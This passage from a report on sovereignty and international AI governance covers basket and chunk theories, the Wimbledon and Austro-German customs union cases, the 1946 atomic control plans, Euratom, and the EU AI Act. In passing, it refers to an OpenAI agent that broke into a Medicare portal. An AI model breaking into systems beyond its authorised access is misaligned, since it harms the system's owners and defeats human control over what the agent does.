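| Political relationships between states | The Soviet Union kept friendly governments in power in Eastern Europe | Its choice of government |

The leases also include the Panama Canal Zone and Guantánamo Bay. The last two rows of the table, the minority treaties and Soviet domination of Eastern Europe, differ in kind. The minority treaties took away a legal right but, as the political scientist Stephen Krasner found, had little visible effect on how governments treated minorities. Soviet domination changed nearly everything in practice while leaving states' legal rights intact. If sovereignty means legal authority, the East European states kept it but could not use it. The minority treaties hardly belong in the table if sovereignty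 means actual control.

Fowler and Bunck also argued that states that never had the power to refuse did not start with the full set of rights, but had different baskets from the beginning, depending on their circumstances. A chunk theorist explains a lease or a servitude by saying that the state first held every right and then freely agreed to give one up. But Cuba accepted the Platt Amendment because the United States would not otherwise end its military occupation, China leased its ports under threat, and nobody asked the East Europeans for their consent.

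### Philpott's objections

Philpott defends the traditional view, first by arguing that breaches of sovereignty are comparatively rare. Fowler and Bunck thought there were too many states with limited sovereignty to dismiss as oddities, but they counted only the limits. Philpott suggests multiplying the number of states since 1648 by the number of policy areas each has governed, such as taxes, schools, courts, religion and defence, and then by the number of years. He expects the cases where other states respected sovereignty to far outnumber the breaches.

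This objection succeeds against the claim that limits on sovereignty are routine, because that claim requires also counting the cases without limits. Philpott does not do this count either, and it would be hard to do well. Counting the subjects a state controls, for example, would make Hungary look mostly sovereign in November 1956, when Soviet tanks were in Budapest, because it ran its own schools, forests, post offices and marriage registers. The count also does not affect whether sovereignty *can* be divided, since one stable case would show that it can, however rare such cases are.

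Philpott is right about duress. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint has lost his money involuntarily, but nobody concludes that ownership comes in degrees. Similarly, duress explains how a state lost a right, but it doesn't settle what sovereignty means. Fowler and Bunck do undermine a more comfortable idea that often accompanies the chunk theory, which is that limits on sovereignty are mostly bargains between free parties. Many of those limits were not freely agreed.

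His third objection is that the basket theory defines sovereignty too broadly. If a sovereign is anything with some collection of rights, then provinces, city councils and perhaps large companies are sovereign too, and the word means no more than "authority". Ohio has more people, money and police than Nauru, and its courts decide far more cases, yet Nauru is a sovereign state and Ohio is not. A basket theorist cannot explain this by counting rights. Fowler and Bunck's explanation is that other states treat Nauru as sovereign and do not treat Ohio that way. But that explanation relies on recognition, not on the basket of rights, and recognition is much more like a chunk, though not perfectly so, since about half the world's governments recognise Kosovo and the rest do not.

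Philpott's last objection is that the basket theory cannot explain why states protest violations of their sovereignty. At the Washington Conference of 1921, China asked the other powers to respect its territorial integrity and independence. It also asked them to declare every special right they claimed in China, and to treat any undeclared right as void. If China's sovereignty had been only the rights it held that year, he argues, China would have had nothing to protest, because a foreign power that took another port would have changed the contents of the basket without wronging anyone. He compares international politics to basketball on a vacant lot, where players foul one another constantly, but the contact counts as a foul only because they all accept the rules.

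I find this objection the most damaging of the four. It refutes the version of basket theory that equates a state's sovereignty with the rights it currently holds, but a basket theorist can instead distinguish the rights a state holds from those it is entitled to, and say that China held fewer than it was entitled to. But if every state is entitled to the same rights, the theory has adopted the chunk theorist's principle of equality.

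The two sides are partly talking about different things. James (1999), in *The Practice of Sovereign Statehood in Contemporary International Society*, describes a common use of the word in which sovereignty is "like a bundle of separable rights", and says that the bundle survives when a state renounces or loses some of its contents. James himself calls a state sovereign if its constitution is not part of another state's. This is a yes-or-no test, so a state can be fully sovereign whichever rights it holds. The historian James Sheehan (2006), in *The Problem of Sovereignty in European History*, argues instead that sovereignty is a chunk in doctrine and a basket in practice. That distinction is a little too neat, because leases, servitudes and court rulings also divide rights, and they are legal doctrine as much as practice.

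### Krasner's four senses

Part of the disagreement comes from the word itself. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, separates four things that people call sovereignty:

- Interdependence sovereignty is a government's ability to control what crosses its borders, such as goods, money, people, ideas and disease.
- Domestic sovereignty is the structure of authority inside a state, together with how well it works. This was the main concern of Bodin and Hobbes.
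- Vattelian sovereignty is the exclusion of outside authority. Krasner named it after Emmerich de Vattel, an eighteenth-century Swiss jurist, having earlier called it "Westphalian". He changed the name because the Peace of Westphalia of 1648 had almost nothing to do with the principle.
- International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states, and with it the capacity to make treaties.

A state can have any of these kinds of sovereignty without the others. Somalia in the late 1990s could not control its borders, but no outside power governed it. The Soviet satellites had recognition and seats at the United Nations but were not free of outside authority. Zaire in the 1990s had recognition but little working government. Krasner concludes that sovereignty is "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together", and cites Fowler and Bunck. But his basket contains four kinds of sovereignty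 and theirs contains particular rights, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

Philpott denies that the first kind, control over what crosses a state's border, is sovereignty, because it concerns power and not authority. This report's definition also excludes it. The distinction is still useful for analyzing the Medicare intrusion, in which Australia lacked only that control and had the other three kinds. A treaty might have given Australia some authority where the agent was running. To make such a treaty, Australia would have had to use its international legal sovereignty, and the other state would have had to give up some of its Vattelian sovereignty.

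In Krasner's account, states give up autonomy in four ways. Under a convention, such as a human rights accord, a government accepts limits whatever the other signatories do. Under a contract, it accepts them only as long as the others comply. Coercion leaves the weaker state worse off but with some room to bargain, while imposition leaves it no room to bargain. An agreement to let inspectors halt training runs would almost certainly be a contract, because few governments would let a foreigner stop their best laboratory if a rival's could carry on. A contract of this kind is easier to reach than a convention because each side gets something, but it is also more fragile because one defection removes everyone's reason to stay.

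In a 1999 book that Philpott also reviewed, Krasner makes the larger claim that rulers have always broken the rules of sovereignty when it suited them, while still professing them. He calls this "organized hypocrisy". Philpott's complaint about counting applies even more strongly here, because Krasner wrote "always".

A later proposal rejects both the chunk and basket theories. The abstract *A Sovereignty Taxonomy rather than Monolithic, Basket, or Rejectionist Sovereignty* objects that basket theorists treat a federal province or a partly independent territory as a state with fewer rights. It proposes classifying political bodies by which features of sovereignty they have, as biologists classify animals by their features rather than their size. The abstract treats Krasner as someone who rejects the concept of sovereignty, which is hard to reconcile with his own description of it as a basket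 of goods, but it is right to object to measuring sovereignty by quantity. A state that has given up its currency and a state that has given up its army have each lost one right, but nobody would call them equally sovereign. However, classifying states by their features assumes, as the basket theory does, that a state can have some features without the others, so the proposal is best read as an improvement to that theory. It also suits plans for overseeing AI, because knowing that a plan moves three of the eight rights over training is not much use without knowing whether they include the right to make the final decision.

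### The ship and the customs union

International courts have had to decide what happens to sovereignty when a state binds itself, and have done so without choosing between the two theories. The Permanent Court of International Justice faced this question in the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923). The *Wimbledon*, an English steamship chartered by a French company, was carrying 4,200 tons of munitions from Salonica to the Polish naval base at Danzig. On 21 March 1921, the director of the Kiel Canal, which runs through German territory, refused to let it in. Poland and Russia had not yet concluded their final peace, and Germany, as a neutral, had forbidden arms shipments to either. But Article 380 of the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it. The ship waited eleven days and then went round Denmark.

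Germany argued that a neutral's rights in wartime were an essential part of its sovereignty, which it could not have renounced in advance. A follower of Hobbes might have said the same about control of the militia. The Permanent Court rejected the argument and declined to see "an abandonment of its sovereignty" in any treaty by which a state promises to do something or not to do it. Such a promise restricts how the state exercises its rights, but "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". The Court accepted that a limit on sovereignty is a reason to read a doubtful clause narrowly, but it found the meaning of Article 380 clear.

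*Clinching the Concept of Sovereignty* describes this clever reasoning as a way round the tension between sovereignty and binding rules. If making a promise is an exercise of sovereignty, keeping it is hardly a loss of sovereignty. But the argument has no obvious limit, because it would also cover a treaty in which a state agreed to obey another state in everything. The case was also a poor example of a state freely choosing to bind itself, since Germany had signed at Versailles under threat of renewed war. (The law has since changed, and under the Vienna Convention of 1969 a treaty obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force is void.) Three of the twelve judges dissented, including Max Huber, who later wrote the Island of Palmas award.

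Another of the dissenters stated the missing limit eight years later. In March 1931 Germany and Austria agreed to negotiate a customs union. Each would keep its own customs service, and changes to the common tariff would need both governments' agreement. But Austria's peace treaty, signed at Saint-Germain, made its independence "inalienable" without the consent of the Council of the League of Nations. The Council asked the Court whether the union was compatible with that treaty and with a later promise Austria had made at Geneva in 1922.

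*Individual Opinion by M. Anzilotti* defines an independent state as one with no authority over it except international law. A dependent state, such as a vassal or a protectorate, has a superior that "can legally impose its will". Restrictions under general law or treaties, "however extensive and burdensome", do not make a state dependent unless they put it under another state's legal authority. Economic weakness does not make a state dependent either. Austria had accepted severe limits on its army and economy in the Treaty of Saint-Germain, which still described it as independent.

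On that definition, the customs union would have left Austria's independence intact. Anzilotti voted against it anyway, because the treaty also forbade acts that might *compromise* independence, and he took this to include acts that merely put it at risk. Germany's economy was much larger than Austria's, and many people in both countries already wanted a political union. The Court advised against the customs union by eight votes to seven. The two governments had dropped the plan two days earlier (Hansard, 1931).

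Anzilotti's test treats the status of a state as a chunk theorist would, while letting the contents of the basket vary. It distinguishes a state that has promised a great deal from one that takes orders, but it is less clear about a state that takes orders on only one subject.

### An inspector who can stop a run

Suppose States A and B sign a treaty that lets an inspector appointed by B enter any data centre in A and order a frontier training run there to stop for up to 30 days. A's own law makes the order binding on the developer.

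Under *Wimbledon*, A has exercised its sovereignty by agreeing to this and has not abandoned any. If the inspector stops a run that A's defence ministry wants, A's most likely objection is that national security is an essential right it could never have signed away, but the court rejected that argument when Germany made it about neutrality. A can still exploit any vagueness in the treaty. Suppose the developer says that it has finished training and is only using the model to produce practice problems for the next one. If the treaty does not say whether that counts as a training run, A has an argument that it does not. Huber and Anzilotti, who dissented, would have gone further and, in case of doubt, not read a treaty as limiting a state's freedom to protect its own security. For the clause to work, the treaty has to spell out such details.

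Timing is a more serious difficulty. The Court awarded money 29 months after the canal director turned the *Wimbledon* away, which was adequate for a ship that had lost thirteen days. If A wrongly obstructed the inspector, the developer would have finished the model, and probably replaced it, long before any similar court ruled.

The result of Anzilotti's test depends on details the clause leaves out. If the inspector could only report a danger, and A then had a duty to order the halt itself, A would have a burdensome obligation but no superior. Under the clause as written, the inspector gives the order. If he also takes instructions from B's government and nobody can review his decision, B can legally impose its will inside A, at least for 30 days and on one subject.

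On Anzilotti's view, a state can become dependent by giving up control of a single subject. He counted protectorates as dependent, though many ran their own internal affairs and gave up only their foreign policy. The reason may be that foreign policy includes the power to make treaties, which the Court called an attribute of sovereignty. A state without that power cannot negotiate an end to any of its obligations. Still, it would be odd to call a state a vassal over a few data centres. An inspector who can halt training runs does not take away A's power to make treaties, so I think A remains sovereign under both Anzilotti's view and the Court's. I would be less sure if the treaty had no exit and B alone decided what counted as a frontier run.

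Giving A the same right over runs in B would help, because neither state would then be the other's superior. Having the inspector answer to a joint agency would also help, but it would not fully solve the problem, because Anzilotti's definition of independence excludes subjection to a group of states as well as to a single one. A would still want a vote in the agency, and someone outside it to decide whether the inspector had exceeded his powers.

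Chunk theorists would describe the clause as a heavy obligation on a fully sovereign state, while basket theorists would say A has one right fewer in its basket. The developer would have to stop the run either way. The difference matters more for questions the treaty does not address. Under the chunk theory, A keeps authority over everything its promises don't cover. The basket theory includes no such presumption, so a stronger partner can dispute each of A's rights separately.

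### Divisible sovereignty and empire

Britain used that kind of argument in India. Kathiawar, a peninsula on the west coast, contained some two hundred small states, and in the 1860s British officials disagreed over whether it was British territory and how far they could intervene there. Under Austin's doctrine, either the chiefs were sovereign and Britain should leave them alone, or they were not and Britain should govern them like anyone else in British India.

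Henry Maine, an English jurist who was the legal member of the Viceroy's council, rejected both answers in an 1864 minute. He wrote that sovereignty in international law is a collection of separate powers, such as making war and peace, administering justice and legislating, and that different holders can have different powers. He held that independence, however, could not be divided, and that only the British government in India had it. How the other powers were shared with a particular state was a question of fact for officials to settle case by case. *Sovereignty, International Law, and the Princely States of Colonial South Asia* quotes a blunter remark he made in 1887, that indivisible sovereignty belonged to Austin's system and not to international law.

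In the minute, Maine held that the chiefs kept an important right, immunity from laws made elsewhere, which they would have lost if Kathiawar had been British territory. But he thought Britain could intervene even if the chiefs had more rights than he allowed them. He argued that the great powers of Europe would not stand by while a group of small neighbours fell into anarchy. Dividing the rights so carefully therefore gave the weaker side little protection when the stronger side wanted to act.

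Britain also acquired small rights with little formality. In 1879 the Government of India passed an act requiring a licence to capture wild elephants. Saksena recounts in *Jousting Over Jurisdiction* that a year later the government applied the act to an area that included Keonjhar, one of the 600 or so princely states that covered about two-fifths of the subcontinent. The language of Parliament's statutes shifted in the same direction. Acts of 1861 and 1876 described princes as in alliance with the Queen, but an act of 1889 described them as under her suzerainty. In 1906 the Privy Council in London held that people in Kathiawar who lost a case before British officers could not appeal to it, because those officers were acting politically and not as judges. Britain therefore exercised judicial power there without the supervision that came with it at home.

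British officials also had the final say over which powers were in each state's basket. The Indian States Committee (1929), a British inquiry into relations with the princes, still devoted a paragraph to Maine's view of sovereignty. But it declined to list what Britain could and could not do as the paramount power, and declared that "paramountcy must remain paramount".

Edward Keene (2002), in *Beyond the Anarchical Society*, argues that India was no exception and that Europeans ran two international orders at once. Among themselves, they came to insist on equal and undivided sovereignty so that states with different religions and governments would leave one another alone. Elsewhere, they divided sovereignty, took the parts they wanted and justified this as spreading civilisation. Keene traces the second practice to Grotius, whose defence of divided sovereignty seems liberal when applied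 to a people and its king. But Grotius also wrote in defence of the Dutch East India Company, which signed treaties with Asian rulers for the exclusive right to buy their spices and left those rulers to do much of the governing.

This history explains why governments that won independence in the twentieth century favour the chunk theory. In 1960 the United Nations General Assembly called on the colonial powers to transfer "all powers", without conditions, to the peoples they ruled, who would have been familiar with offers of only some powers. But the history does not show that divided sovereignty is always a trick. The Swiss cantons and the American states divided theirs without anyone colonising them, and rulers have often used undivided sovereignty to keep critics away from their prisons.

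Such a government has a practical reason to distrust a halt clause, even if it hosts no frontier training runs today. If others decide what counts as a frontier run, they can lower the threshold until it covers runs that a poorer country has only just become able to afford.

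## International ownership of atomic energy: the plans of 1946 and Euratom

In March 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, five consultants to its State Department proposed that an international body should control all the world's uranium and own every plant that made material for bombs. They worked for seven weeks, visited the bomb plants, and set out the plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired the group. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, and three executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell. Historians call their report the Acheson-Lilienthal report because Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee that appointed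 them. The State Department published it for discussion but did not adopt it as policy.

### Why inspection looked hopeless

The consultants started with what most people then proposed, which was to outlaw atomic weapons and send inspectors to check. They gave this up because a peaceful atomic programme and a bomb programme share most of their steps. A reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium, so an inspector who found one running would have found nothing illegal and would have to work out what its owner meant to do with the plutonium.

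The practical difficulties were also severe. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates out the kind of uranium used in bombs, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants doubted that able people would take the job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind, and would not recognise a factory that worked on an unfamiliar principle.

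The consultants worried mainly about rivalry between states. A government that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a good reason to start a secret programme of its own, and every inspection casts doubt on a country's good faith in front of its citizens. They thought no amount of technical skill would make inspection reliable as long as states ran the plants themselves.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed changing what was illegal. If only the international body may mine uranium, any other mine is itself a violation, or a "red light" in the report's words, and an inspector who finds one does not need to ask what the ore is for. Inspection would still be necessary, but it would be much easier.

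### What the Authority would own

The consultants called the new body the Atomic Development Authority and gave it only the "dangerous" activities. An activity was dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of sufficient quality, and turning that into a weapon. The Authority would therefore have a monopoly on uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives. States and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine and run small research reactors under licence. Later they could also run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would mix with other material so that it could not easily explode. About half of all atomic power would come from the Authority's own plants, as a by-product of making fuel for the other power stations.

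The Authority would own or lease uranium and thorium deposits, run the mines and refineries, and own the production plants and stockpiles. It would keep title to the fuel it leased to others, which would give its staff a reason to visit the reactors. States would transfer to the Authority the rights to hold the material and to license its use, along with much of the right to inspect. Barnard and colleagues said little about punishment. They expected the line between safe and dangerous to move, but did not settle whether the member states, the UN Security Council or the Authority would redraw it. If the Authority suspected secret work at a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could request access from the state concerned. They thought this procedure intruded little enough on sovereignty to be practical.

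The line was in doubt almost at once. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, gathered a group of the project's scientists to reconsider how much safety denaturing provided, according to a State Department press release of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The doubts proved right for plutonium when the United States exploded a device made from reactor-grade plutonium in 1962.

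In 1946 the production plants and the weapons laboratory were all in the United States, at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos. The Authority would take them over and build similar ones in other countries. Barnard and colleagues admitted that it could not defend them, since a UN guard would be little more than a token against the host's army. A member state could not lawfully take back the plants on its soil, but it could probably seize them by force within a day. The other states would then have comparable plants on their own soil and could respond. Hobbes thought that courts were useless to a sovereign without soldiers. Barnard and colleagues accepted that the Authority would own the plants without having soldiers, and relied on a balance among the states that had them.

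### What Baruch changed

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority and most of its functions. It loosened the ownership requirement slightly, asking for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. Baruch dismissed objections based on "narrow sovereignty, which is today's phrase for yesterday's isolation".

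Baruch's main addition was punishment. He listed five offences, from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work, and wanted the penalties to be as immediate and certain as possible. Under the UN Charter, any of the Security Council's five permanent members could veto sanctions. Baruch proposed that no state should be able to use this veto to protect a violator. He argued there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

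Barnard and colleagues had left roughly unchanged the right to act against a state that broke the agreement, while Baruch wanted states to pool it. The Security Council then had eleven members, and without the veto, any seven could have ordered sanctions against the Soviet Union, including the use of force. Delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *international faces to the sun*. Their doubt was reasonable, because punishing a great power for keeping atomic bombs would probably have meant war, whatever the voting rule.

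Baruch also fixed the order of steps more firmly. In its covering letter to the consultants' report, Acheson's committee had written that the United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, and had left the date to the American government. Baruch said the United States would stop, dispose of its existing bombs and hand over its full know-how only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place. Because the consultants had insisted that the Authority begin with raw materials, other countries would have had to admit the Authority's geologists while the United States was still producing weapons.

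### Gromyko's objections

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order on 19 June, beginning with a convention to ban the production and use of atomic weapons. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report of his speech, states that countries would have to destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. Gromyko later denied that he meant to leave enforcement to national governments. He said the Security Council could impose sanctions, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. In July he defended the veto and called sovereignty one of the cornerstones of the United Nations (Otago Daily Times, 1946).

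On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report that largely followed the American plan, including the ban on vetoes. The vote was ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a New York Herald Tribune article in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The majority held that a ban on atomic weapons could not by itself protect states that complied from those that cheated. They concluded that the ban had to be part of a treaty creating a full control system, according to a telegram published by the Wilson Center (1946).

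Gromyko set out his case at length six weeks later, in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and sixth meeting* (1947). He called the American proposals one-sided and said they came from a wish to secure a monopoly for one country, though he thought no such monopoly could last. He argued that a full control system would take time to design even if the work went smoothly, so making the ban wait for it meant postponing the ban indefinitely. Meanwhile, he said, the United States was using its continued production of bombs as a "lever for political pressure". He also complained that the Authority would have "even the right to possess and manage the plants".

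Gromyko said that everyone agreed violators should face sanctions, and that the dispute was about who would decide on them. Article 27 of the Charter required the five great powers to be unanimous. He argued that dropping this rule would mean designing the system on the assumption that the great powers were its most likely violators. He was right, but the assumption was sensible, since few other countries could have built a bomb.

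The talks never recovered. In 1948 the United States, with most members' support, proposed suspending the commission's work. Dmytro Manuilsky, representing the Ukrainian Soviet Republic, told the UN Security Council that the proposal was "designed to wreck" the General Assembly's resolutions on atomic weapons. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly dissolved the commission in 1952.

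### Sovereignty or sequence?

Gromyko's speeches support two explanations of the failure. Either the Soviet Union would not give up authority over its mines and plants at all, or it would not do so while the United States still had bombs.

A good deal of evidence suggests that the order of steps in the transition mattered. Barnard and colleagues assured American readers that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed at any point in the transition, and Soviet officials could read this assurance too. The consultants saw that the order might decide whether other states accepted the plan, but they left it to the negotiators because it would not affect how the finished system worked. This was a mistake, because the order could prevent the system from being finished.

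Destroying the American bombs first would probably not have been enough, though, because Gromyko also objected to the finished system, in which the Authority would run plants on Soviet soil. In March 1947 he told the Security Council that a majority in the control agency might take one-sided decisions, and that the Soviet people could not count on its goodwill. In June the Soviet Union proposed its own control plan, which had periodic inspections but left ownership with the states.

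The Soviet objection was also narrower than the talk of sovereignty as a cornerstone suggests. In February, Gromyko accepted that the control agency could decide matters of inspection by majority vote. The Soviet Union was therefore willing to pool part of the right to inspect, but it refused to transfer ownership or give up its veto over punishment. Although Gromyko spoke of sovereignty as a single chunk, he bargained over it as a basket of rights, some of which could be shared.

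Stalin may not have wanted an agreement on any terms. According to the introduction to the University of Maryland's document collection *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, he and Molotov, his foreign minister, watched the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb. It also never became clear how much sovereignty the United States would have given up. It could offer to do without the veto at fairly little risk, because it expected to be in the majority. But in August 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain, and two thirds of the Senate would have had to approve a treaty that gave away Oak Ridge.

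The order of the plan's steps explains better than ownership does why the Soviet Union rejected it in 1946. But the Soviet Union would probably have rejected a plan with a fairer order too, because the agency that took ownership would have had a pro-American majority.

### Euratom's title to plutonium

Eleven years later, in March 1957, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to common ownership of fissile material when they signed the treaty that created the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom. Article 86 makes "special fissile materials", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of the Community. Article 87 gives states, companies and individuals who have properly obtained such material an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to the treaty's rules on safeguards, supply and health. The arrangement was less strange then than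 it seems now, because American law also kept fissile material in public ownership until 1964.

Euratom has very little of what an owner normally has. Under Article 89, a company that holds enriched uranium bears the loss if the market price falls and keeps the gain if it rises. Euratom does not own natural uranium, reactors or enrichment plants. Its title covers only material under its safeguards. These do not extend to material that a state is processing for its weapons, and France, a member, tested its first bomb in 1960.

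Most of Euratom's practical powers come from parts of the treaty other than Article 86. The chapter on safeguards gives its inspectors access to plants. The same chapter allows the European Commission, which enforces the rules, to withdraw material from a company that breaks them, including natural uranium, which the Community has never owned. In 1990 the Commission used another of the chapter's penalties to put a German fuel manufacturer, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under outside administration for four months after the company mistakenly sent enriched uranium to the United States.

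The Community's ownership hardly affected how member states ran their power stations, but it has mattered more in law. In 1978 the European Court of Justice relied partly on this ownership when it ruled that member states could not join a planned convention on guarding nuclear material unless the Community joined as well. The members therefore lost some freedom to make treaties on their own.

Article 86 transfers ownership to the Community rather than delegating it, because under the treaty a member cannot cancel the Community's title by itself, though it can leave Euratom. Britain had well over 100 tonnes of civil plutonium, the largest such stock in the world, when it left Euratom together with the European Union. The withdrawal agreement provided that fissile material in Britain would cease to be Community property at the end of 2020, and the plutonium stayed where it was. Common ownership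 had left possession and use with the holders, which made it easy to undo and was also part of the reason it had been easy to accept.

### A monopoly on advanced AI

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue that governments should reconsider the 1946 idea of international ownership for AI. In their version, which they call an International Monopoly, states would place the most advanced AI under one body. They compare this with a non-proliferation regime, with intrusive monitoring of every country's AI development, and with the dominance of a single power. They argue that an International Monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than supervising everyone's development, but might erode national sovereignty.

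Emery-Xu and colleagues rely partly on deterrence. States that pooled their resources might give the joint body such a long technological lead that nobody would think it worth trying to catch up. A rival would then need a long time to become dangerous, so the monitors would not have to catch everything. Barnard and colleagues also wanted their Authority to lead the world in knowledge, but mainly so that it would recognise cheating, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues expect the lead itself to discourage cheating. That requires the lead to last, and they note that competitors often matched a new advance in AI within months or even faster, though they think this could change as AI systems begin to speed up research. They conclude that it is too soon to say whether a monopoly would be more feasible than non-proliferation or verification.

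An arrangement that preserves more of a state's sovereignty over one right might also reduce it over another. Under an international monopoly, a state would admit fewer inspectors but would lose the right to train frontier models or license its companies to do so. This loss would fall mainly on the United States and China, which would also face the question of who goes first, as states did in 1946.

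### What corresponds to fissile material

Several physical facts about uranium and plutonium made international ownership attractive in 1946. The nearest equivalents to these materials in AI are the specialised chips used for training and the finished model weights.

| | Fissile material | Advanced chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a developer do without it? | No bomb is possible without it | Not at the frontier, but better methods reduce the number needed | Yes, by training another model |
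| Can a thief copy it? | No | No | Yes, and the owner still has the original |
| Ordinary uses | Few in 1946 | Very many | Very many |
| Time from seizure to use | Up to 12 months, in Baruch's estimate | Weeks or months of training | Possibly hours |

Chips are the closer match. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe algorithms and data as easy to copy and hard to police, whereas computing power depends on physical equipment from a narrow supply chain. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. This is a tighter bottleneck than uranium ore, which occurs on every inhabited continent.

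But the bottleneck in chips might not last as long as the one in uranium. Barnard and colleagues relied on a fact of physics: no natural material except uranium could sustain a chain reaction. They wrongly expected that nobody would reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on earth in the foreseeable future, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Yet a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so controlling uranium would still have worked. No comparable law fixes how much compute a dangerous model needs, and better methods have been reducing the amount needed for a given level of performance.

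The "red light" is also harder to reproduce for AI. In 1946 hardly anyone had an ordinary reason to mine uranium, so a secret mine was clear evidence of a violation. The owner of a hall full of advanced chips may be using them to serve customers, forecast the weather or train a forbidden model. Inspectors would again have to find out which, and the consultants wanted to avoid that problem. An authority could avoid it by owning every large collection of chips, but it would then be running much of the world's computing industry.

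Spreading data centres among countries would work roughly as it would have for reactors, because a state that seized the chips on its soil would not get anyone else's. But spreading copies of the weights would give each host the complete model, and one theft anywhere would end the monopoly.

The closest AI equivalent to leasing denatured fuel is letting people use a model over the internet while the authority keeps its weights. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention this as a way to keep advanced AI out of the hands of malicious actors and rival states. It improves on denaturing in one respect, since users never receive anything they could convert into a weapon. But a model can do serious damage simply by running, whereas a reactor that burns its fuel as licensed does not produce a bomb. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal did so without anyone stealing or altering its weights.

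Euratom's division of ownership would do little to help oversee AI development. If a treaty gave a common body title to the chips but left developers an unlimited right to use them, any developer with enough chips could still start a frontier training run. The common body would need the right to decide what the chips are used for, whether or not it owned them.

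## The European Union and its oversight of general-purpose AI models

Before the six founders of Euratom gave it ownership of their plutonium, they had shared decisions about coal and steel. In April 1951 they signed the Treaty of Paris, which created the European Coal and Steel Community and put their coal and steel companies under a nine-member High Authority. The treaty left every mine and steelworks with its owner, but the High Authority could tax production, fine companies for fixing prices, and issue decisions that bound companies directly, without any act of a national parliament. It decided by majority, and its members could not take instructions from governments. Britain stayed out, and its prime minister, Clement Attlee, called the proposed authority "utterly undemocratic".

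In practice, governments kept more control than Attlee feared. Unsold coal piled up in the late 1950s, and in 1959 the High Authority asked the Council, in which each state had a minister, to declare a "manifest crisis", which would have let the High Authority set production quotas. The Council refused, and governments dealt with the glut through their own measures.

The European Union (EU), which grew out of that Community, now uses the same method for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different kinds of task. Its 27 members have given one body, the European Commission, the power to supervise the companies that make these models.

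### How the Court turned a treaty into higher law

The Commission's decisions owe much of their force to two judgments of the European Court of Justice. The first concerned Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch company that had imported a chemical from West Germany and paid 8 per cent duty, up from an earlier rate of 3 per cent. The treaty creating the European Economic Community forbade members to raise duties on each other's goods, but the Dutch government argued that an importer could not rely on the treaty in a Dutch court. In 1963 the Court ruled for the company, saying that the states had "limited their sovereign rights, albeit within limited fields", and that individuals could enforce the ban in national courts.

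A year later Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer, refused to pay an electricity bill of 1,925 lire because Italy had nationalised a power company in which he held shares. Italy's Constitutional Court had held that the nationalisation law prevailed over the treaty because it was newer. The Court of Justice disagreed in *Costa v ENEL*, holding that member states had accepted "a permanent limitation of their sovereign rights", so no later statute could override Community law.

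Lawyers call this rule primacy, and it goes well beyond the *Wimbledon* judgment. Germany had promised to keep the Kiel Canal open, but a German law closing it would still have bound German officials. Under primacy, a national court has to set aside a national law that conflicts with EU law. The rule comes from the Court's case law, which governments acknowledged only in a declaration attached to the Lisbon Treaty of 2007, not in the EU treaties themselves.

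"Permanent" proved too strong a word. Article 50 of the EU Treaty, in force since 2009, lets any member leave two years after giving notice, or sooner if the others agree. Britain used it to leave in January 2020.

### The AI Act's threshold and powers

Member states and the European Commission share enforcement of the EU's 2024 AI Act, an arrangement that *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls a hybrid. National authorities supervise most AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Under Article 88, the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office.

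The Act's heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which could cause large-scale harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, passes this threshold in about two weeks, and 100,000 such chips pass it in less than three days. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, above the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and it can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

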